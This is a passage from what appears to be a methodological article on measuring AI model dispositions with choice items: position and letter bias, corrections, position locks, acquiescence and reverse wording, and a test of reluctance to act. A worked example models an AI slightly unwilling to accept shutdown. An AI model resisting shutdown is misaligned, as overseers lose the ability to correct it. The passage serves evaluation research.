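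SCOPE needs only the answers a model picks, so it works with closed models. Jeong and colleagues tested it on eight models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, using 500 questions each from MMLU and CommonsenseQA and asking every question five times. Their main score combines consistency with correctness. SCOPE raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on CommonsenseQA from 0.853 to 0.911. The gain came from greater consistency, since the share of fully consistent answers that were right fell from 91% to 87% according to their table, although the paper's text gives different counts.

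This placement rule is unsuitable for measuring dispositions. Suppose a model with no preference picks the first option 80% of the time. SCOPE would put the target first in 20% of the items, so the model would choose the target only 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) and would seem to dislike it. If the tester had named the other option as the target, the model would seem to dislike that one instead. With the target first in half the items, the model would choose it 50% of the time, whichever option was the target.

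### Measuring bias by label frequencies

Researchers often judge these corrections by how evenly a model uses the labels. Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, proposed a measure of this kind called choice Kullback-Leibler divergence (CKLD):

CKLD = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the share of questions whose right answer has label i, and q_i is the share of the model's answers with that label. The measure is zero when p_i equals q_i for every label. Choi and colleagues designed it for question sets in which some labels are right more often than others. In their simulations with four options, an older measure based on accuracy per label was lowest when the model picked A 25% of the time, even if A was right 55% of the time.

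A disposition test has no p_i. Suppose the tester assumes an even split and always puts the target at A. An unbiased model that chooses the target 80% of the time then gets a CKLD of 0.22, although this reflects a real preference rather than bias. A model that always picks A on half the items and always picks B on the other half gets a CKLD of zero, even though it ignores the content.

*Bits or permutations?* describes a way to separate these cases when every option appears equally often in every position. The spread in letter frequencies then equals the share of questions whose chosen option changes with the order, multiplied by how unevenly the model uses the letters on those questions. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), dividing out a PriDe prior made the letters more even but barely changed the share of answers that depended on order. A correction can therefore improve a frequency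 measure even though most of the order-dependent answers still change with the order.

### Why better accuracy is not enough

A correction that raises accuracy has changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but it may not have recovered the strength of each preference. An error in the correction that is too small to change a quiz answer could still reverse a preference as weak as the one in the portfolio example.

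PriDe's corrections can be unreliable for individual answers. On MMLU, it changed 11.8% of Llama-30B's answers. Of those changes, 31% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. On disposition items, the tester would see a similar number of changed answers but wouldn't know which were improvements.

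A better check is to fully balance a random sample of the disposition items and leave them out of the bias estimate. The tester can then compare each item's balanced preference with its corrected preference from a single order. The comparison should cover the direction and size of each preference as well as the average, separately for items with the target at each label. If the balanced and corrected preferences differ by more than the change the tester hopes to detect, the correction is too inaccurate for that test.

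| Access and budget | Options | Suitable method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities or picks, two runs per item | 2 | Both orders, no estimate | Same prompt in both orders |
| Picks, many samples per item | Any | Divide the samples among the orders | Equal numbers in each order |
| Probabilities, slightly more than one run per item | 3 or more | PriDe, with the target spread evenly over the labels | Similar bias in estimation and test items |
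| Probabilities, no new runs | Any | RBCorr | Target equally often at each label |
| Picks, one run per item | Any | Assign equal numbers of items to each order | Only the average is usable |
| Picks, questions with right answers | 3 or more | SCOPE | Not suitable for dispositions |

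## Checking whether the model answered the content or the letter

In a balanced test, a model that ignores the content of the options can look undecided. Suppose a tester asks a value question 20 times in each order, and the model picks the target answer 20 times out of 40. The model may have no preference between the answers, or it may choose B every time.

A weak preference can look the same, because a model that favours the target 55% of the time picks it in 22 of 40 trials on average, and chance typically moves that count by about three.

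Looking at the two orders separately distinguishes a model with no preference, which answers B about 10 times out of 20 in each order, from the model that always answers B, which does so 20 times in each. The second pattern is a position lock, meaning the model returns the same letter in both orders regardless of the content.

Content may still influence a model that locks onto one letter. In the algebra for two options, the more likely letter stays the same in both orders whenever the combined bias is larger than the content preference. Label probabilities would still show that preference, but sampled picks barely do. With a bias of 4 in log-odds, reversing a content preference from 0.4 to −0.4 lowers the target's share of picks by only 1.4 percentage points, so locked items help a tester very little in detecting a change.

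### Eighteen dilemmas and nine models

Won and colleagues looked for locks with 18 dilemmas written in Korean, each a choice between two values, such as consistency and mercy, or candour and care. No law, safety rule or contract settled the choice, and the two options were similar in length and framing. Each of nine models answered every dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each orientation.

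The researchers summarised each model's answers with an extremity index. If P is the share of draws in which the model chose a designated option, then:

extremity = average over items of 2 × |P − 0.5|

The index is 1 if the model chooses the same option every time on every item, and 0 if its choices split evenly on every item. Evaluators often take a low value to mean that a model is neutral or uncommitted. To check this, Won and colleagues also counted locked items, on which the model's most common letter was the same in both orientations. They excluded items if the letters split exactly evenly in either orientation.

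A dilemma about fairness shows why the second count matters. Claude Fable 5 chose the fair option in 93% of its draws. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 of its draws, and because the fair option was labeled B in half of them, its share for that option was exactly 50%.

Extremity and locked items for each model, from Won and colleagues:

| Model | Extremity | Locked items out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
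| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok 3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

The three models that look least committed are the three with the most locked items. Across the nine models, the correlation between extremity and the share of locked items is −0.986, but most of this follows from the definitions. The most extreme result a locked item can give is 20 draws for one letter in one orientation and 11 for the same letter in the other. The model has then chosen one option 29 times out of 40, which counts as 0.45 in the average. An item with opposite majorities in the two orientations always counts as at least 0.10 and can count as 1. A model with more locked items will therefore almost always have a lower extremity.

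Won and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the correlation as a test. They describe 1 minus the lock fraction as an approximate ceiling on extremity, and eight of the nine models score between 82% and 100% of it. The correlation barely changes without DeepSeek (−0.966) or without the four Anthropic models (−0.991), as expected of an arithmetical relationship. The correlation shows that models with high lock counts usually have low extremity, but it does not show that the locked models have preferences the test missed.

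### How many locks chance would produce

A model with no preference and no bias will sometimes look locked. Its answers are coin tosses, and with 20 tosses in each orientation, the letters split 10–10 with probability 0.176. That leaves a probability of 0.412 for a majority of As and the same for a majority of Bs. The probability of the same majority letter in both orientations is therefore:

2 × 0.412² = 0.339

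On 18 items, an indifferent model would show about 6 apparent locks, with a standard deviation of 2. DeepSeek showed 18, which is far more. An indifferent model would have about a 1.7% chance of showing at least 11, as Opus did, and about a 12% chance of showing at least 9, as Sonnet did. Won and colleagues therefore treat the locks in DeepSeek and Opus as established and leave Sonnet undecided.

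They suggest that more draws or an exact test for each item would make the diagnosis more precise. But more draws alone would not lower this chance floor, which is exactly 50% for any odd number of draws. For even numbers, the floor rises as ties become rarer, reaching 42% with 100 draws per orientation and approaching 50% after that.

An item-level test is better because it uses the size of each majority. If a model has no letter bias, its answers should divide about evenly between A and B over the 40 draws whatever it prefers, because a preference that produces As in one orientation produces Bs in the other. By chance, the same letter would appear 27 or more times on at most 3.8% of items, or fewer than one item in 18. A tester could count an item as locked only if it meets this threshold and has the same majority letter in both orientations. Opus's 40 Bs on the fairness dilemma easily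 meet the threshold, since 40 coin tosses would all match only about twice in a trillion attempts.

The chance floor of 6 applies only to a model that is indifferent on every item. A model with firm preferences on most of the dilemmas should produce fewer locks by chance, so 4 locks could be real even though that is below the floor.

Chance also affects the extremity index. With 40 draws per item, a model that chose A or B with equal probability would score about 0.125 on average, not zero. DeepSeek scored 0.06, which is lower than such a model would normally score. It answered B in 95% of its draws, and a model that did this regardless of content would score about 0.05.

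### The same model through different software

Won and colleagues varied the access path, meaning the software and settings between the tester and the model, to find out whether the locks came from the path or from the models themselves. They first tested the Claude models through Anthropic's subscription command-line client. They then repeated the test through the company's API, which lets a program send prompts directly, and then with reasoning allowed at the highest effort setting. They first tested DeepSeek through a general client for AI agents that restricted its output, and later through its own API with reasoning allowed. DeepSeek has no result for the middle step because it returned empty replies when it had no room to reason.

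| Model | Measure | Client | API | API with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Lock fraction | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | Lock fraction | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Extremity | 0.06 | none | 0.63 |
| | Lock fraction | 1.00 | none | 0.22 |

This is much better evidence than the correlation. A tester who used only the first access path would have described DeepSeek as almost perfectly neutral, but the same model made clear choices on most of the dilemmas through another path. Won and colleagues conclude that the first figures did not measure values, but they do not claim that the later figures are the models' true values.

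The effect of reasoning is less clear. Nearly all of the rise in Opus's extremity came from the move from the client to the API, and reasoning was off in both. When reasoning was allowed, Opus used it on only 127 of 720 prompts, and never on nine of the dilemmas. Its locked items fell from 7 to 4, which is a small change, and 7 was already close to the chance floor.

Reasoning is not necessary to avoid a lock. At the two lowest effort settings, Claude Opus 5, a later model, never reasoned on the English versions of the dilemmas, yet it was locked on at most one item and had an extremity of about 0.95. Raising the effort until it reasoned on 22% of prompts changed neither figure noticeably. On the Korean versions, when explicitly asked to reason, it did so on 68% of prompts but was locked on three items.

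The language of the prompt also affects whether a model reasons. With the same settings, Opus 4.8 reasoned on 21% of the Korean prompts and 78% of the English ones. Reporting only that reasoning was switched on therefore leaves out how often the model used it.

### Hidden instructions and refusals

A client usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the question. Won and colleagues tested its effect by adding a typical system prompt for AI agents to the API runs and changing nothing else. The share of draws for the designated option moved by an average of 0.17 per item for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet.

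The added prompt did not reproduce the client's results, however. With it, Opus's answers differed from the client's by 0.34 on average, slightly more than the 0.31 without it. The experiment shows that a system prompt can change the readings, but the cause of the lock in Anthropic's client is still unknown because the client's instructions are not public.

The instructions also affected whether Opus answered. Through the API, it refused in 74 of 720 draws, on the grounds that one letter would misrepresent a judgement that depended on the situation, or that the decision was not its to make. It never refused through the client. In a separate run, the added system prompt cut its refusals from 85 to none. Opus may therefore have produced some of the locked letters because its instructions left no room to decline. This would not explain Sonnet's results, since Sonnet did not refuse in either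 setting.

If two versions of a model are accessed in different ways, the difference in access can look like a change in the model. Opus changed sides on four of the 18 dilemmas between the client and the API, even though the model was the same. GPT-5.5 moved by less than 0.01 between OpenAI's client and API, but by 0.25 with a third client. Both versions need to run through the same client, with the same client version and reasoning settings.

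Won and colleagues also found that their first parser had created a false lock. It accepted an A or B anywhere in a reply. On a dilemma about pleasure and discipline, Haiku declined in 26 of its draws with sentences such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The parser extracted letters from these refusals, so the item appeared locked. When the researchers accepted only replies that began with A or B, 13 valid draws remained and the lock disappeared.

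Haiku's total did not change, because a different dilemma now counted as its one locked item, so the total alone would not have revealed the error. A separate parsing fault had earlier given Gemini an extremity of 0.11, which rose to 0.80 when the researchers collected the answers again.

### A five-step check

Won and colleagues turn their findings into a procedure:

1. Present every item in both orientations.
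2. For each item, record whether the most common letter is the same in both.
3. Report the share of locked items next to every extremity score.
4. Do not interpret a low extremity until the lock fraction, with its uncertainty, has been compared with the chance floor and a tolerance set in advance.
5. If there are more than a few locks, also report extremity for the items on which the model's letter changed with the content.

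The fourth step guards against the common mistake of concluding that there is no lock because a small test did not detect one.

Opus looks very different after the fifth step. Its extremity through the client was 0.17 on the 11 locked items and 0.62 on the other 7. Sonnet's was 0.09 on its 9 locked items and 0.87 on the other 9. Neither model looks neutral on the items where its answers followed the content.

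But this selection makes a model look more committed than it is. Items on which the model has no preference are the most likely to drop out, so a model with firm views on 7 questions and none on the other 11 would appear firm overall. The selection would also raise the score of a model that answers at random, from 0.125 on all items to about 0.21 on the items where its majority letter happened to switch. Won and colleagues describe the score on the selected items as informative but not as a replacement for the score on all items.

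The selection can also mislead a tester who compares two versions of a model. If the old version engages with 7 items and the new one with 12, the two averages cover different sets of items. Comparing only the items that both versions engaged with solves this, but the result then doesn't cover the other items.

Disagreements in direction are safer to interpret than differences in strength. Won and colleagues counted two models as disagreeing on an item only if one chose the designated option in more than 60% of its draws and the other in fewer than 40%. A model that always chooses the same letter stays at 50%, so it cannot produce such a disagreement. GPT-5.5 and Grok 3 disagreed on ten of the 18 dilemmas by this rule. The rule would miss most cases where a preference only weakens, such as a fall from 90% to 65%, because the rate does not cross 50%.

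### When a lock is only a tie-break

Won and colleagues call a position lock an invalid reading because it reflects the letter and not the value. This seems right for a model that ignores what the options say. But a model might also read both options, find them about equally good, and always break the tie by choosing the second. Its score of 50% would then fairly describe its preference.

Buchanan and Foster provide evidence for this second explanation. They gave seven open-weight models three kinds of portfolio pairs, showed each pair in both orders, and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. In the first kind, one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk. In the second, the higher return came with more risk. In the third, a formula fitted to the choices gave both portfolios the same value.

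| Type of pair | Choices decided by position | Average strength of content preference (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both counts | 0% | 6.1 |
| Higher return for more risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equal value by the formula | 42% | 1.8 |

None of the 1,260 pairs with a clearly better portfolio produced a lock. The models therefore read the options, and position mattered more as the choice became closer. The algebra predicts this pattern if a lock appears whenever the position bias is larger than the preference.

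The models may still have preferred one option in a pair that the formula scores as equal. With an average preference of 1.8, an unbiased model would pick its favourite about 86% of the time. Preferences were probably weaker in the locked pairs than in the rest, but the models may have had real preferences in some locked pairs.

Results from pairs of identical portfolios suggest that a model's letter bias can grow when the options are the same. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the gap between the two letters averaged at least 7.7 in log-odds on these pairs, compared with an average bias of 1.4 on ordinary pairs. A strong lock on a close question therefore doesn't mean that the model is equally biased on other questions.

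In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino tested how position bias changes as questions become harder to decide. They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The easiest version included a passage containing the answer, the second left out the passage, and the third offered two answers unrelated to the question. Position bias was almost absent in the first version and grew steeply as uncertainty increased. They also report that the bias was especially strong when models judged which of two replies was better or more persuasive, a task much closer to a disposition item than a factual question is.

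These results fit tie-breaking, but they do not show that it causes every lock. Removing a passage changes the length and form of the prompt as well as the uncertainty. And the models in both studies mostly answered by content when they had a clear reason to, whereas DeepSeek gave the same letter on all 18 dilemmas.

### Robust, fragile and indifferent choices

Position should break a tie only when the model has no preference. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, separate this case from one in which position overrides a real but weak preference. They compare answers at temperature 0, where position can completely hide a weak preference, with answers at temperature 1, where the model should choose the preferred option more often over many samples in both orders.

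| Class | Temperature 0, both orders | Temperature 1, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Same option each time | That option chosen more than half the time |
| Fragile | Same position each time | One option chosen more than half the time |
| Indifferent | Same position each time | Each option chosen half the time |

Their example gives option a a value of 5, option b a value of 5.1, and whichever comes first a bonus of 0.2. At temperature zero, the first option always wins. To imitate temperature 1, they add a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option. Option a then wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, compared with 87.5% for b. Across both orders, b wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference for b.

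Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on pairs of paint colours for a child's room, at four levels of quality. At temperature zero, every model chose the same position at least 98% of the time at every level. With 600 draws for each pair, mostly at temperature 1, eight of the twelve combinations of model and level showed a statistically significant preference for one colour. In a similar test with résumés, five of the twelve did.

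This evidence suggests that many locks are not pure tie-breaks. But the preferences were small, often about 55% to 45%, and the researchers chose these colour pairs because neither option won consistently. The results show that locks can hide weak preferences, but they don't establish how often locks hide strong ones.

Whether a model is classed as indifferent also depends on the number of draws. With 600 draws, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a split of about 56% to 44%, so a smaller preference will often pass for indifference. Bias makes a preference harder to detect. With a bias of 4 and a content preference of 0.4, the split is 50.7% to 49.3%, and the tester would need about 2,800 draws for the same chance of detection. If label probabilities are available, the tester doesn't need to sample. A preference is robust if it is larger than the bias and fragile if it is smaller but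 not zero. If it is zero, the model is indifferent. These classes assume that the bias is the same in both orders.

### Telling a tie-break from a failure to read

Yin and colleagues also found that the favoured position depended on how good the options were. GPT-4o-mini always chose the first of two excellent résumés and the second of two weak ones, even at temperature 1. Claude 4 Sonnet chose the first colour in 91% of comparisons among the best colours and the second in 98% of comparisons among the worst. The favoured position could not have changed in this way if the models had ignored the options, so both must have used the content to some extent, even though they then chose by position.

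This suggests several checks on a locked model:

| Check | Expected from a tie-break | Expected from a failure to read |
|---|---|---|
| Items with one clearly better option | The better option in both orders | The same letter in both orders |
| One option improved in small steps | A switch to that option at some point | No switch |
| Items of different kinds or quality | The favoured position may change | The same position throughout |
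| Label probabilities in both orders | Any weak preference shows as a difference | No difference |

The last check is not enough on its own, because a model that read the options but was indifferent between them would also show no difference. The second check is useful because it measures the bias in the same units as the options. Buchanan and Foster estimated that listing an option first had the same effect on Llama 3.1 8B's choices as raising that option's expected return by 4.5 percentage points.

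The same estimates suggest that asking a model to reason first is not a reliable way to reduce position bias. When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their thinking before choosing, the estimated position bias grew in all four and changed direction in one. The models' preferences also became stronger, but not enough to offset the larger bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first now favored an option as much as about 14 extra percentage points of return.

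By these criteria, DeepSeek's lock looks more like a failure to use the options than a tie-break. It chose B on nearly every draw across 18 different dilemmas. If it was breaking ties, it must have been almost indifferent on all of them, yet it made clear choices on most when it could reason. Opus is harder to judge. It engaged with 7 of the 18 dilemmas through the same client, so it could read them, and the 11 locked ones may have been those where it found the options most evenly matched.

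Items with an obvious answer could have settled the question, but Won and colleagues' test had none. A tester can add some to any disposition test, using the same format and client. If the model picks the better option in both orders on all 20 such items, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails to read the options on fewer than 14% of such items. Harder dilemmas may still produce locks, but a general failure to read the options would then be an unlikely explanation.

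## Separating the disposition from wording and social desirability

A model that picks an obviously better option in either order can still answer a disposition item for a reason unrelated to the disposition. It may prefer the word "No" to "Yes", agree with most statements regardless of topic, or choose whichever answer sounds better. Swapping positions and letters can't cancel these preferences because they follow an option's text, just as a preference for its content does.

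Suppose a tester asks "Would you accept being shut down?" in every orientation and finds balanced log-odds of −0.9 for Yes against No. That figure is the sum of the model's willingness, d, and its preference for the word Yes, w. The tester then asks "Would you resist being shut down?", to which a willing model answers No. The log-odds of Yes are now −d + w, and suppose they come to −0.3. The subtraction that removed the letter bias works here too:

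d = (−0.9 − (−0.3)) / 2 = −0.3

w = (−0.9 + (−0.3)) / 2 = −0.6

This model is slightly unwilling to accept shutdown and has a stronger preference for answering No. A tester would report that it accepts shutdown 29% of the time after asking only the first question, or 57% after asking only the second.

### Do models prefer Yes or No?

People tend to agree with statements regardless of content, a bias called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it with questions about legal texts. In a neutral version, Braun asked whether a clause was "valid" or "void". In other versions, the question was "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", to be answered Yes or No.

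In English, changing the neutral question to the plain yes-no question raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. In the "disagree" version, No meant agreement, but four of the five models still gave more No answers than they had given negative answers to the neutral version. Braun concluded that models tend to answer No whatever it means. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

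This conclusion depends on the neutral version being unbiased, but that version always listed the same option first. Llama-3.1-8B chose that option for 86% of the English questions, so part of the apparent shift to No could be the loss of a preference for the first option.

Comparing the two yes-no versions avoids this problem. A model that answers by content should say Yes to one and No to the other, so half of its answers should be Yes. In Braun's English counts, 58% to 65% of the answers are Yes for four of the models, and 47% for GPT-4o. Llama-3.3-70B said Yes to 37% of the plain questions and 92% of the "disagree" ones. By this comparison most of the models prefer Yes, although the double negative may have confused them, and the instructions always listed Yes before No. Testers should therefore measure the direction of this bias in their own model and format.

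### Comparing forward and reverse items

Personality questionnaires deal with acquiescence by mixing forward items, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, with reverse items, such as "I keep my cool". In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item questionnaire of this kind to 56 models (46 with public weights and 10 proprietary) and compared the results with those of 20,993 people.

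Answers run from 1 to 5, with a midpoint m of 3. Let θ be the trait and b the bias towards the high end of the scale. Leaving out noise, a model's average answers to the forward and reverse items are:

forward average = θ + b

reverse average = 2m − θ + b

Suppose a model averages 4.0 on the forward neuroticism items and 3.6 on the reverse ones. Adding half the difference to the midpoint of 3 gives a trait score of 3.2, close to neutral. Subtracting the midpoint from half the sum gives a bias of 0.8. A test with only forward items would make this model look anxious, with a score of 4.0, while a test with only reverse items would make it look calm, with a score of 2.4 after converting the answers (6 − 3.6).

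The same equations show what drives the differences between models. If trait and bias vary independently, the covariance of the two averages is:

Cov(θ + b, 2m − θ + b) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

The constant 2m has no effect, and the terms that combine trait and bias are zero. A positive covariance therefore means that the models differ more in bias than in the trait. Without noise, both averages have a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b), so their correlation ρ is (Var(b) − Var(θ)) / (Var(b) + Var(θ)). Rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

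bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

The table applies this formula to the correlations that Meyer and colleagues report.

| Trait | Correlation, models | Bias share, models | Correlation, people | Bias share, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | 86.5% | −0.73 | 13.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 82.0% | −0.74 | 13.0% |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | 90.5% | −0.75 | 12.5% |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | 80.5% | −0.69 | 15.5% |
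| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 84.0% | −0.82 | 9.0% |

Apart from rounding, these shares match the published ranges of 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Five models gave every item the same number. Excluding them lowers the range for models to about 78–87%, so they don't account for the result.

However, these shares describe differences between models, not how much of any one model's answers comes from bias. If every model had the trait to the same degree, all the variance between models would come from bias, even if each model answered mostly by content. Developers train assistants to behave in similar ways, so this probably raises the share attributed to bias somewhat. But Meyer and colleagues found that the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, which is harder to explain if the models share a strong trait.

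The shares also don't measure how much bias would remain after counterbalancing. In the main run, the answer scale always ran in the same direction, so b combines a preference for agreeing with a preference for certain numbers or positions. Swapping could have removed the second preference. The researchers repeated the test with the scale reversed for every item, which doesn't separate the two. They suggest reversing it for half the items, which nobody has yet tested.

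Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the bias was also not a general tendency to agree. Proprietary models had about half the bias of open-weight ones on the researchers' index (0.23 against 0.48), while the average person scored 0.09. The human figure understates how biased individuals are, because their biases cancel in the average of a large group.

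Bias can also make a poor test look reliable. Testers often measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to different items agree more closely and has a maximum of 1. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, those with almost no reverse items had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 in models. On evenly balanced instruments, the items barely correlated and alpha was negative. The share of reverse items correlated with the agreement between items at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. A high alpha on items worded in one direction could therefore come entirely from a consistent bias.

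Models sometimes misread negatives, which could make their answers to reverse items look inconsistent. But when Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse personality items that contained a negation, the correlations changed by no more than 0.08. The evidence from choices between gambles is harder to interpret because, in one task, the position of the risky option changed together with whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that treats losses differently from gains would therefore look biased toward one position.

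### Separating reluctance to act from a preference for No

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built a test called FLIPACT to measure when a model considers an action justified. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. Language models recorded what each tool does, and a fixed rule then computed the answers.

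The rule places each situation on a scale where zero is normal and gives each tool a direction and a size. The evidence for acting is how much closer to normal the tool brings the situation:

evidence = |state before| − |state after|

| Person's state | Tool | State after | Evidence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly cold (−1) | Blanket (+1) | 0 | +1 | Yes |
| Slightly cold (−1) | Ice bath (−2) | −3 | −2 | No |
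| Very hot (+2) | Ice bath (−2) | 0 | +2 | Yes |
| Very hot (+2) | Blanket (+1) | +3 | −1 | No |

All four questions require the same knowledge of blankets and ice baths, so a model has to use the person's state to answer correctly. The recorded sizes of the tools are imprecise. A model from another family gave the same size for only two thirds of them, though the two sizes never differed by more than one step. In simulations, errors at that rate barely changed the ranking of the models.

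Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and fitted a curve to each model's answers:

log-odds of Yes = a × (evidence − τ)

The slope, a, measures how sharply the model's answers change with the evidence. The crossing point, τ, is the amount of evidence at which the model answers Yes half the time. The correct boundary is just above zero, so a positive τ means the model is reluctant to act.

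Dong and colleagues call the slope the model's sensitivity, a term from signal detection theory, which studies how observers tell signals from noise. The slope measures how well a model tells justified actions from unjustified ones, not how small a change in disposition the test could detect. The crossing point is closer to a disposition, since two models can judge situations equally well but differ in how ready they are to act.

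The slope rose with size in most model families. In the Qwen3 family, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The crossing point did not depend on size in the same way. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models with a well-determined crossing point, 18 were reluctant to act.

The curve describes these answers only roughly. The median rate of Yes was between 13% and 17% when the tool made things worse and between 40% and 52% otherwise. Within each group, the amount of evidence made little difference. Nine of the 21 models never reached 50%, so their crossing points come from extending the curve beyond the data. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign and ranking of the crossing points.

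The crossing point can also move when a model gets better at judging situations but no more willing to act. Signal detection theory computes separate figures for judgement, d′, and reluctance, c, from the hit rate H (acting when it should) and the false-alarm rate F (acting when it shouldn't):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Across the models, τ was almost exactly −0.09 + 3.22 × c/d′. If c stays at 0.6 while d′ rises from 0.8 to 1.6, τ falls from about 2.3 to 1.1. A tester comparing two versions should therefore report c and d′ along with τ.

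### Splitting the crossing point

A reluctant model and a model that simply prefers the word No both have a high crossing point. To separate them, Dong and colleagues gave 16 models three reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where No means that the model would act. They recoded the answers so that every curve showed the chance of acting. A preference for No, b, then raises the crossing point in the original wording and lowers it in the reversed ones:

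τ(original) = threshold + b

τ(reversed) = threshold − b

For GLM-4-32B, the original crossing point was 2.56 and the reversed one averaged −4.28. Half their sum gives a threshold of −0.86, and half their difference gives a preference for No of 3.42. The original crossing point is the sum of the threshold and the preference.

| Model | Original wording | Reversed wordings | Threshold | Preference for No |
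|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.62 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| phi-4 | 1.45 | 2.93 | 2.19 | −0.74 |

GLM-4-32B and Qwen3-14B look equally reluctant in the original wording, but only Qwen3-14B is reluctant in both wordings. The figures for GLM-4-32B are rough because −4.28 is outside the test's evidence range of −3 to 3.

Three Qwen3.5 models had the same pattern as GLM-4-32B. Dong and colleagues conclude that the other twelve models are reluctant even without a preference for No. However, only seven of the twelve stayed reluctant in all three reversed wordings, and two others had no usable curve in any of them.

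The split also assumes that "wise" and "mistake" are exact opposites. A model could reasonably answer No to both if it thinks an action is harmless but pointless. This can't fully explain the four models' strong preference for No, because the tool makes matters worse in 705 of the 1,880 questions (38%), yet these models usually answered Yes to only 9–26% of the reversed questions.

As a check, the researchers applied the split to a model that returns a probability instead of a word and so can't prefer Yes or No. Its estimated preference was −0.20, with an uncertainty of 0.24, so the method correctly did not find a preference.

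Rewording a question without reversing it can also change the measured result. At least 15 of the 16 models remained reluctant under five alternative wordings, such as asking whether the tool is "appropriate", but some of these wordings lowered the median crossing point by more than half a unit.

### Reliability and agreement with other tests

Dong and colleagues split the questions in half at random and compared the results from the two halves. Reliability was 0.959 for the slope and 0.991 for the crossing point. When all questions about the same situation were kept in the same half, these figures fell to 0.906 and 0.973, still high. But a preference for answering No is also repeatable, so a reliable crossing point may not reflect willingness to act.

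The researchers also compared 18 models' results with those on four outside benchmarks. BFCL tests whether a model calls a software function when one fits the request. QuestBench tests whether a model can tell if it has enough information to solve a problem. When2Call tests whether a model can tell when to call a tool and when to reply in another way, and When2Tool tests whether it can tell if it needs a tool.

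| Benchmark | Correlation of slope with d′ | Correlation of crossing point with c |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| QuestBench | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| When2Call | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| When2Tool | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The slope agrees with three of the four benchmarks, and still does after controlling for model size. The crossing point mostly doesn't, and its one sizeable correlation, with BFCL, falls to 0.21 when the three models most ready to act are excluded. FLIPACT therefore gives better evidence about a model's judgement than about a general disposition to act.

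A training experiment shows how a stronger preference for one answer word can look like a change in disposition. Dong and colleagues shifted the internal activity of copies of four models towards Yes, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. The crossing point fell in all four models, from 2.33 to −2.11 in Qwen3-8B. But most of this change switched direction when the wording was reversed, so on FLIPACT the training had mainly strengthened a preference for Yes.

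To find out whether readiness to act had changed too, they trained further copies of two of the models only to say Yes more often. They then tested these copies and the originally trained models on two benchmarks whose answers don't include Yes. The original training moved both models further towards acting than the Yes training did, so it had changed more than their preference for saying Yes. On Qwen3-8B, however, the Yes training had at least half as much effect as the original training.

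### Matching how desirable the options sound

Reversing the wording doesn't remove social desirability, the tendency to give the answer that makes a good impression. A model that favors calm-sounding answers will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", as a calm model would. In the equations for forward and reverse items, this tendency counts as part of the trait.

A tester can instead offer two options that sound equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) introduces a personality test of 30 such pairs. One pairs "Treat all people equally" with "Complete tasks successfully", and another pairs "Often feel blue" with "Don't put my mind on the task at hand". The model uses a seven-point scale to indicate which statement describes it better. In the ordinary Likert format, it rates each of the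 same 60 statements separately.

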